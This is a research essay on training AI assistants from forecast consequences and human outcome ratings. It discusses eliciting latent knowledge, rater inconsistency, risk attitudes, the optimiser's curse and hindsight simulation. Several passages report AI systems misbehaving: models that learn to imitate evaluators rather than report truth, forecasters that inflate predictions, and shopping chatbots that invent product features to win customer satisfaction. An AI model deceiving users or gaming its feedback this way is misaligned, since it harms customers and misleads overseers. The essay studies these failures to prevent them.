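| Plain facts | Off the pill and sleeping six hours; shaking and a racing heart in the first fortnight; one hospital visit | Somebody chose the facts |
| Verdict | "Came off the pill successfully after some initial discomfort" | The describer has already judged the outcome |

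Raw records leave the least room for the describer's judgement, but training involves too many for people to read, and a person may not understand even one of them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that sends its operator camera footage and laser measurements. The operator has the same data as the drone's AI but cannot interpret the laser measurements, so the AI may know much more about the objects around the drone.

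Verdicts are quick to read, but "successfully" both describes and evaluates the outcome, and "initial discomfort" could refer to a hospital visit. Raters who approve of this summary are largely repeating the describer's judgement. If the describer is an AI model, the value judgement comes from a machine, although the split was meant to leave it to people.

For most advice, plain facts are the best compromise. Developers can let raters ask follow-up questions and check a random sample of descriptions against the records. Christiano and colleagues also suggest having two AIs debate which future is better, to help people notice important considerations. But the debaters would ultimately support their claims with the reporter's answers, so a debate cannot make up for a reporter that simulates human beliefs.

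### Research in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution existed that would work even in the worst case, and the team hoped to make significant progress within a year. The problem is still open, and Anthropic lists it among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

Friedl and colleagues prove that a model can learn to imitate its evaluator even if every judgement during training is correct. This can happen when feedback depends only on the model's behaviour and the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, a fully capable model will always imitate the evaluator. The main theorem shows that this failure is possible, not that it is likely, and it does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings. It also assumes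 that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, which leaves out much of the difficulty of translating between them.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct them from the description. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), these descriptions are readable and informative, but they include false claims about the text being processed, at a rate that does not fall with training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) finds that an oracle's stated confidence can fail to reflect the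 uncertainty in its activations. Raters would need other checks before they could safely rely on these tools to describe an outcome.

Other methods try to find what a model treats as true without using human answers to the hard questions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on the language model Llama 3.1. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods became more than 10 percentage points less accurate. On statements from a fact-checking website, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. They were also about as confident about political value claims as about mathematics. A describer built with these methods might base its account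 of a rent cap's effects on which political side favours the cap. The models were fairly old and small, and the tests did not cover methods that retrain the whole model.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose changing the training data instead. They would record most text as "someone claimed x" and reserve plain factual statements for direct measurements, proven results and hypotheses. Asking whether x is true would then differ from asking what people would say. The paper sets out requirements for this labelling but no finished algorithm. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, then asking it to meet the standard of an ideal one. The model might instead aim for the standard of a very thorough human evaluator, which is how ARC's earlier proposal failed.

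Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes a plan to find step-by-step explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour, and to use them to predict when a model will stop telling the truth. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

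## Asking people to rate outcomes

Once raters know what would happen, they have to judge how good it would be. The easiest way is to rank the outcomes from best to worst. But a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, which is needed to calculate an expected value.

### Why a ranking is not enough

Suppose a café has a 50% chance of success. Two raters both rank success above keeping the job, and keeping the job above failure.

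| | Success | Keeping the job | Failure | Expected value of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | Leave |
| Second rater | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | Stay |

The raters rank the outcomes the same way and share a forecast, but their values support opposite choices. A ranking alone is still enough to decide some cases. In the sleeping-pill example, the forecaster gives tapering a higher chance of good sleep and a lower chance of harm than stopping at once, so tapering is the better choice for anyone who ranks relapse between good sleep and harm.

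A standard-gamble question measures the distances. The developer asks the rater to choose between keeping the job for certain and a gamble that gives success with probability p and failure otherwise, then varies p until the rater has no preference. If that happens at p = 0.7, keeping the job has a value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than how a person ranks the outcomes, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. Their result, as Buchak explains in *Decision Theory*, is that if a person's choices between gambles obey certain axioms, those choices determine the person's values completely, apart from the zero point and the unit. The values form an interval scale, like Celsius. On the first rater's scale, the step from the job to success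 is 1.5 times the step from failure to the job. Doubling every value or adding ten to every value would not change any decision.

Standard gambles do not make different raters' scales comparable. Setting everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1 gives all raters the same range, which is a decision about how much each person's feelings count.

Ordinary RLHF infers how much better one answer is than another from how often raters choose each. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that these estimates can be badly wrong. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry formula treats the two improvements as about equally large. In their main example, one model is better by 0.2 on each of two prompts, while the other is better by 100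 on a third because it avoids a serious medical error. They prove that no training method that uses only better-or-worse comparisons can always find the best available model.

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and said it took them 6–10% longer than just choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with a squared error 56% lower than a model trained on the choices alone. The first model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data it was tested on, but the result still shows that the amounts contain information that the choices lack. Developers could ask the same question about outcomes. However, the payments were hypothetical. A dollar also matters less to a rich rater than to a poor one, so Whitfill and Slocum rescale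 each rater's amounts.

### Whether people have values to report

People can give a number in a standard gamble even if they have never thought about the question. Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in two collections of AI feedback.

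In one collection, 100 raters had scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers picked three pairs of prompts they judged to mean the same thing. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of 281 cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In the other collection, a rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

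These errors don't simply cancel out. The more consistent half of the harm raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Some of the instability may come from forecasting. To score the reactor prompt, a rater has to guess whether anyone could use the answer to cause an accident. Raters scoring a described outcome would not have to guess this, so their ratings might be steadier, but these collections contain no ratings of outcomes.

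People can also respond too weakly to quantities, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) contains an example, though the study had a different purpose. It asked 374 people in the United States to rate behaviour from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). One group gave an average rating of 3.14 to someone who drove an hour out of their way to give a friend a lift to work. Another group gave 3.01 when the detour took one second. The friend gets to work either way, which may justify part of the similarity. Duration mattered more for children left alone in a car on a hot day, where the averages were −3.35 for two hours and −1.87 for two seconds.

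If raters give a month of insomnia nearly the same value as a year of it, the policy earns little extra reward for advice that shortens the insomnia. Developers could ask raters about one month and multiply the value by twelve, but this assumes that the twelfth month is as bad as the first.

A third problem is that people mispredict feelings. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 kidney patients, who spent about nine hours a week on dialysis, with 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, and they rated their mood at each beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). They also estimated what their average mood would be in other circumstances.

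| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured mood | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimated mood on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimated mood without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

Healthy people expected that they would be unhappy on average if they were on dialysis, but the patients' actual mood (0.70) was almost as good as that of the healthy people (0.83). This gap could be due to chance, and the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.23. Only 35% of the patients invited took part, but those who declined described a similar mood.

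A healthy rater who puts a value on "needs dialysis" is therefore forecasting, badly, how dialysis patients feel. The forecaster can predict this too, if its descriptions of outcomes include how people in that situation report feeling. Raters would still have to decide how much mood matters compared with achievement, meaning and identity, which people also value, as Riis and colleagues note.

### Telling firm attitudes from weak ones

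Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers keep using human feedback, but ask some questions again later, in different words or in a different order, and give less weight to answers that change. Repeating every question would be expensive, but repeating a small share would help.

Standard gambles also let the developer check whether a rater's answers are consistent. Suppose a rater is indifferent between keeping the job and a 50% chance of the café succeeding. The job then has a value of 0.5. Suppose the rater is also indifferent between part-time work and a 50% chance of keeping the job, with failure as the alternative. Part-time work should then have a value of 0.25. If the rater demands a 60% chance of success before giving up part-time work, the developer should not rely on any of these numbers.

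Consistency checks miss raters who understand a question differently but stick to their own reading. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may always take it to mean comforting. Discarding inconsistent raters also affects the result, as the 13-point difference shows. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether discarding them would produce a better reward model.

Discussion may help people form firmer views. In an online exchange about *Human-AI Complementarity*, the researcher Sophie Bridgers suggested asking carefully selected people to deliberate, with incentives to reflect and an AI that points out contradictions. A commenter replied that people are inconsistent even in neutral settings and that their conclusions depend on what they happen to have read. Some people may also consider snap judgements an important part of being human. The commenter would instead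 look for an account of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement.

Deliberation can reveal which opinions people abandon at the first objection, but it can also create opinions that nobody held before. Developers could test for this by giving a second group different reading material and asking both groups again some months later.

### Attitude to risk

Even firm values and accurate forecasts do not determine a choice, because people differ in how much risk they will accept. The standard illustration comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Someone can have $1 million for certain, or take a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Thoma and Weisberg report the values that the philosopher Lara Buchak uses for this case: 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. The gamble's expected value is

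0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.09

so expected utility theory recommends it over the certain million, which is worth 1. Many people would still take the million.

Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function R of the chance of getting at least that much:

REU = u(worst) + R(chance of at least the middle result) × [u(middle) − u(worst)] + R(chance of the best result) × [u(best) − u(middle)]

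R rises from 0 to 1 as the chance does. If R(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. For a cautious person with R(p) = p², the gamble is worth

0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901

which is less than 1, so this person takes the million. The two people agree about every probability and every value, and still choose differently. Buchak argues that the rule connecting beliefs and values to choices is up to the individual, as the values themselves are. There are limits, however. As Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains, improving any possible result must always make a gamble better.

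Caution also distorts the standard gamble. The cautious person is indifferent between $1 million and a chance p of $5 million when p² × 2 = 1, which makes p about 0.71. A developer who took 0.71 as the value of $1 million, on a scale where $5 million is 1, would value Allais's gamble at 0.73 and recommend it, but the person would turn it down. The person's answer of 0.71 mixes a value with an attitude to risk, much as an ordinary rating mixes a value with a forecast. To separate them, the developer needs a question that involves no chance, such as whether going from nothing to $1 million matters as much as going from $1 million to $5 million.

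Defenders of expected utility reply that it can handle such people. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) describes how to do this by valuing each outcome together with the act that led to it. In the cautious person's calculation, winning $5 million has a value of 2 and a weight of 0.01. The orthodox version keeps the true probability of 0.10 as the weight and lowers the value to 0.2. The win contributes 0.02 to the total in both calculations.

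This may rescue expected utility as a theory of rational choice, but it doesn't help developers split the feedback. The value of $5 million now depends on the gamble that produced it, so raters can't judge the outcome on its own. Developers would do better to treat caution as a third input, separate from value judgements and forecasts, and decide openly who sets it. An assistant could ask users how much risk they want to take with their own careers, but the level of caution in a city's rent policy is a political choice.

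Discounting, or giving less weight to later benefits, raises the same difficulty. Suppose a plan reduces a city's welfare by 1 unit now and adds 2 units 20 years later. Someone who discounts by 2% a year values the benefit at 2/1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.35 and supports the plan. Someone who discounts by 5% values it at about 0.75 and opposes the plan, even if the two agree about what will happen and how good it will be at the time. Hanson's sample welfare measure settles this by fixing the discount rate in advance. Developers could instead have people rate the whole 20 years as a single outcome, so that the rating includes the discounting, but people who are insensitive to duration will do this badly.

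### Whose ratings count

The choice of raters can decide what an assistant recommends. Riis and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. Suppose 0 means death and 1 means full health, and an operation would cure half of the patients and kill the other half, giving it an expected value of 0.5. An outcome value model trained on healthy people's ratings would score the operation higher than staying on dialysis, and training on patients' ratings would reverse that order.

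Patients know more about dialysis, but they seem to overrate life in good health. They thought they would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, while the healthy people averaged 0.83. Few raters have recent experience of both dialysis and good health, so it makes sense to use patients' reports when writing the descriptions, whoever does the rating.

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose that a system should follow the considered preferences of the people it affects. These would be the residents if the system serves a local government, or everyone if it affects all of humanity. By that standard, the raters for advice on sleeping pills should arguably include other road users, since drowsy drivers could injure them.

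### Whether a model can replace the raters

Training produces far more outcomes than people can rate, so an outcome value model has to predict most of the ratings. Language models can do this very well on familiar material. Schröder and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings.

They suspected that the models were relying on familiar wording, so they took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words in each. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Across four models, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.97–0.99 on the original scenarios to 0.46–0.64 on the altered ones. All four models are old, and current ones interpret text much more accurately,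 so these figures are a poor guide to the size of current errors. But they do show that a model can agree almost perfectly with people on familiar cases and still make serious errors on unfamiliar ones.

Newer models still answer differently from people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models released up to mid-2026 as substitutes for survey respondents. The best model scored 0.81 on an overall measure of realism, compared with 0.89 for real answers from the same people and 0.82 for a simple statistical model fitted to other respondents. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several effects on people's judgements but did not consistently match their size. An outcome value model with the same weakness could rank success, the job and failure correctly and still give the wrong advice about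 the café.

Even matching average ratings may not be enough. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five models and two groups of people about a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet. The models ranked the doctor's moral character as people did, but judged the whistleblower to be more helpful and less self-interested than people did. A model that reaches the same verdict as people for different reasons may disagree with them when the case changes.

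A sensible compromise is to use both. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes that a model rate everything and people rate a sample, with more human ratings where the model predicts poorly. With a simple random sample, the correction is

corrected average = model's average + average of (human rating − model's rating) in the sample

If the model gives 10,000 outcomes an average of 0.70, and people rate a random 200 of them 0.08 lower on average than the model did, the corrected average is 0.62. This corrects the average but not the values of individual outcomes, which training needs. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends models only for estimating averages, and only after researchers have calibrated and validated them on human data. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*,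 found that combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. But their task was fact-checking, where the right answer does not depend on what people value.

The commenter who doubted deliberation thinks that people could eventually stop giving feedback altogether. A committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems could predict the committee's verdict and use that as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. The commenter adds that this could even be safer, because a real committee can be manipulated.

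Bridgers replied that developers would still need some form of human input to check whether the predictions were accurate. They would also have to keep checking, because values change and an AI capable of such predictions might behave differently once in use.

The commenter's conclusion follows if the prediction is accurate, but developers cannot assume that it is. A good record on medical and career advice is evidence about similar advice, but much weaker evidence about outcomes unlike any that people have rated, such as life in a city where nobody needs to work. Developers should therefore keep asking real people about a random sample of ordinary outcomes and a larger share of unfamiliar ones.

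People's views are also least settled on unfamiliar outcomes, so a single committee is not a reliable standard. Developers could describe the same outcome to several committees in different but accurate ways. If the committees disagree, even a perfect prediction of one committee's verdict would partly reflect the description that committee received.

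## Training a model on forecast consequences

Forecasts and outcome ratings affect an assistant only when developers turn them into scores for its answers. Split feedback can reuse most of OpenAI's original training method, but the scores come from a different source.

### The training loop

One round of training works like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, for example four.
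2. The forecaster samples possible outcomes for each answer, for example 20. Likely outcomes come up often in the sample and unlikely ones rarely.
3. The outcome value model scores each outcome. People also rate some of them, so that developers can check the model.
4. A program averages the scores for each answer.
5. A training algorithm makes the policy more likely to give answers that beat the average for the prompt, and less likely to give the others. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point.
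6. From time to time, developers collect real outcomes and new human ratings, and use them to update the forecaster and the outcome value model.

If the forecaster samples outcomes o₁ to oₙ for an answer a, then

score(a) = [u(o₁) + u(o₂) + … + u(oₙ)] / n

In the sleeping-pill example, the expected value is 0.42 for stopping at once and 0.74 for tapering. If the program scored each answer on one sampled outcome, stopping would score higher than tapering about 14% of the time and the same about 30% of the time. With 20 samples each, tapering would score higher more than 99% of the time. If these are the only two answers, their average is 0.58, so tapering is 0.16 above it and stopping is 0.16 below.

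The last stage of OpenAI's recipe uses 31,000 prompts. Four answers per prompt and 20 outcomes per answer would produce about 2.5 million outcomes, so the outcome value model has to score most of them.

Developers have two common ways to carry out step 5. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the policy to generate new answers throughout training and adjusts the policy according to their scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed collection of answer pairs to favour the better answer in each.

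### Training the forecaster only for accuracy

The forecaster should learn only from how well its predictions match what happened. If the policy's score also influences the forecaster's training, the forecaster can raise that score by predicting that everything will turn out well.

Suppose some advice leads to a good result, worth 1, with true probability q, and otherwise to a bad result, worth 0. The forecaster reports p, so the policy's score is also p. If training minimises the Brier penalty minus a small multiple λ of the policy's score, the forecaster's expected loss is

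(p − q)² + q(1 − q) − λp

which is lowest at p = q + λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the forecaster adds ten percentage points to every chance of success. This often leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. But no forecast can exceed 100%, so advice with a 91% chance of success would look as safe as advice with a 99% chance.

The damage is greater for the many answers that nobody tries. Training doesn't reward accurate forecasts for these answers, so the forecaster learns to predict that they are certain to succeed.

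The policy's score can also influence the forecaster by accident. If one network both produces answers and forecasts their consequences, an update meant to improve its answers may change its forecasts too. Developers who try several forecasters and keep the one that produces the highest-scoring policy are selecting for optimistic forecasts. It is safer to give the forecaster its own weights and to choose between forecasters only by their accuracy on real outcomes. Similarly, the outcome value model should learn only from people's ratings.

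Some systems for training AI agents mix the roles more freely. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a language model simulates the user or software tool the agent deals with, and a model given a separate prompt scores the agent's success as 1 or 0. If the same model does both, its errors in the two roles are likely to be correlated. For example, a model that wrongly treats a refund as completed will probably also count the task as a success.

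### The optimiser's curse

Even an unbiased forecaster can skew a policy's training, because training favours answers whose value the forecaster overestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) describe the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. An analyst whose estimates are right on average will still tend to overestimate the option that looks best, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to look best.

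Suppose a policy writes several answers, each worth exactly 0.5, and the forecasts of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Number of answers | Average overestimate of the best-looking answer, in standard deviations | Its average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |

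The proof that this happens in general is short. Call the answer with the highest forecast the winner, and the answer with the highest true value the best. The winner's forecast is at least as high as the best answer's forecast, and its true value is no higher than the best answer's true value. Therefore

winner's forecast − winner's true value ≥ best answer's forecast − best answer's true value

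The right-hand side averages zero because the forecasts are unbiased, so the left-hand side, the disappointment from choosing the winner, averages at least zero.

The curse is weaker when the answers' true values differ. If three answers are worth 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the forecaster picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.054 on average. The original article gave less than half this overestimate, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after a reader noticed an error in their simulation. Errors that all the answers share also do less harm. If the forecaster is too optimistic about everyone's sleep, whatever the advice, the ranking stays the same.

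In a single decision between equally good options, the curse causes only disappointment. Training can turn it into a real loss, because the policy learns whatever features the overestimated answers share. Suppose answers that recommend a certain herbal tea are worth 0.45 and other answers 0.50, but the forecaster overestimates the tea answers by 0.10. The policy will learn to recommend the tea every time, which raises its forecast value from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers its real value to 0.45.

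Checking the forecaster beforehand might not reveal this. If one answer in a hundred mentions the tea, the average error is only 0.001. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatments, but the treatment it recommends achieves nothing. That treatment is rare in the data, so the model's errors on it hardly affect its average accuracy.

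### Reducing the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to be sceptical of every estimate and move it towards what one would have expected beforehand. With normally distributed values and errors, the adjusted estimate is

adjusted = prior + w × (forecast − prior), where w = spread² / (spread² + error²)

Here the prior is the average value of answers to this kind of prompt, the spread is the standard deviation of their true values, and the error is the standard deviation of the forecast's error. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and the spread is 0.1.

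| Plan | Forecast | Error | Weight w | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Unusual | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

The unusual plan has the higher forecast but the lower adjusted estimate. If all forecasts were equally reliable, the adjustment would lower the forecasts for good-looking answers without changing their ranking. The adjustment therefore helps training mainly when developers know which forecasts are less reliable.

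Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. He proposes instead setting a minimum acceptable value and choosing the option that would still meet it under the largest errors. With a minimum of 0.6, the familiar plan still qualifies if its forecast is too high by up to twice its typical error, while the unusual plan can tolerate only 0.75 times its own typical error. This method needs no prior, but someone has to choose the minimum, and raising it to 0.72 would mean that only the unusual plan qualifies.

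*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a simpler correction to language models, subtracting a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each answer's score before picking the best answer. With a multiple of 1, the familiar plan scores 0.65 and the unusual one 0.55. All three methods make the policy cautious, but if it never recommends unusual plans, developers will collect no data on them and the forecasts for them will stay uncertain.

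Developers also need to measure the policy's real performance separately from the forecasts that trained it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes keeping some real outcomes out of training and reweighting them to represent the new policy. Suppose the old assistant advised a random half of users to taper and the other half to stop, while the new one advises 90% to taper and 10% to stop. Each outcome after advice to taper then counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, and each outcome after advice to stop counts 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. This method can't evaluate advice the old assistant never gave.

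Keeping only the training updates that appear to help reintroduces the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers an update that makes a model worse by e, where e is also the standard deviation of the measurement error. The update looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement is too high by about 1.53e on average, so a loss of 0.02 appears as a gain of about 0.01. Developers should therefore retest accepted updates on new outcomes.

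### ReQueST: rating simulated behaviour

Researchers had people judge predicted behaviour before language models were widely used. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ReQueST. The researchers trained a simulator on records of how an environment responds to actions, used it to generate hypothetical behaviour, and asked a user to label each step good, unsafe or neutral. They then trained a reward model on the labels, and an agent planned its actions using the simulator and the reward model.

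ReQueST does not show the user random behaviour. It searches for four kinds:

- behaviour that several copies of the reward model disagree about
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward
- behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled so far

Searching for high-reward behaviour and showing it to the user is especially useful against the optimiser's curse. If the reward model wrongly assigns a high reward to something bad, the search is likely to find it, and the user can correct the mistake before any agent acts on it. Developers of split feedback could similarly search for the outcomes that their outcome value model rates highest and show those to people.

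One test involved an agent that had to reach a goal without entering a trap. In the training environment it started far from the trap, so agents trained by ordinary methods, which use feedback only on behaviour that occurs there, never learned about the trap. When the researchers moved the starting point near the trap, these agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST had used feedback on imaginary positions inside the trap, and its agent never entered it. In all these experiments, a program stood in for the user and labelled everything correctly.

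The search can produce behaviour that is impossible or hard to interpret. Reddy and colleagues let developers choose how strongly to favour realistic examples. In a car-racing game, the method worked best when it requested feedback only on behaviour that was possible according to the simulator. In the trap experiment, it needed unrealistic examples to find the danger.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the experiment with real people. An agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena, and in one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator. Another ten hours went into rating simulated clips by drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment. The trained agent collected two apples on average. Training it involved 3 to 20 times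 fewer falls than a standard method, and most of those falls were the contractors' own.

Rahtz and colleagues kept forecasting separate from reward by training the simulator only to predict the next images. The simulator took 16 times as many hours of human work as the ratings. For the ratings, contractors followed instructions to draw higher values as the agent approached an apple and negative values near the edge, rather than deciding for themselves what was good. Even these simple instructions were flawed, because an agent that pursued high values perfectly would walk up to an apple and stay there. The researchers had to add a bonus for eating it.

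### Hindsight simulation

The most direct test of training on simulated consequences is Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Its foresight and hindsight values use the same utility but different probabilities:

foresight value = Σ p_person(s) × EU(s)

hindsight value = Σ p_AI(s) × EU(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as one in which a television has 8K resolution. EU(s) is the utility the person expects in that state, given what they decide to do after the conversation. Suppose an assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, and the customer, now 95% sure of it, buys the television. If getting the right television is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the AI's model of the world has the correct resolution, the hindsight value is −1. The assistant can affect the hindsight value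 by changing what the customer buys, but making a bad purchase sound good does not raise it.

A simulation has to stop somewhere, so Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. Let γ be the discount factor, meaning that each period counts γ times as much as the one before, and suppose the simulation covers N periods. When someone compares two assistants by their users' total utility, leaving out everything after period N changes the difference by at most

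γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward per period − lowest reward per period) / (1 − γ)

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 a week. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total over all future weeks is at most 10. The error is at most 2.5 if the forecast stops after 12 weeks, and 0.04 if it stops after a year. With γ = 0.99, the total can reach 100, and the error after a year could still be as large as 59. The guarantee is useful only if the distant future counts for little, and it covers only the missing periods, not mistakes in the forecast.

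Liang and colleagues tested the method in three settings, with a chatbot advising customers on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a choice of three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see the features. Some were marked "not specified", which gave the chatbot an opportunity to invent a convenient answer.

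The large language model Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two stores and decided what to buy from each. In ordinary training, it then chose between the stores based on their service, while in hindsight training it made this choice after being told whether each purchase met its requirement. Each setting provided 10,000 comparisons for training.

The researchers measured "true utility" with a fixed formula. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that did not meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if the requirement was 8K resolution and the two televisions that met it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scored 0.77.

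These are the results for a small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO in the shopping setting:

| Training feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement, even though nearly all were satisfied at first. DPO works from a fixed set of answers, so it optimises less aggressively, and it did less damage, with a true utility of −0.51. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction but reduced true utility, and hindsight feedback improved true utility.

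The last row of the table suggests that a weak forecaster can still be useful, which is encouraging for split feedback. The chatbot's own model simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger model, but the chatbot could not distort the results by lying, and most of the benefit remained. Still, hindsight training scored only slightly above 0 here, and a chatbot would have scored 0 by persuading everyone to buy nothing.

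In the online study by Liang and colleagues, half of the 200 participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Both chatbots were versions of the small model Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO. Ratings of the immediate-feedback chatbot fell once buyers learned the results.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
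| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Regret is based on whether buyers chose to return the product. The two versions were almost equally popular at first, so a company looking only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. The differences in the other three rows are far too large to be due to chance.

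Training on shopping also had effects beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the average score was 0.44 for the original chatbot, 0.43 after immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight feedback.

In this study, a language model gave all the training feedback, and people tested the finished chatbots. To check whether the model was a fair substitute for people, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority on all ten. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, since a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of matching it on all ten. The scenarios were also fairly easy to judge, because one requirement mattered much more than anything else.

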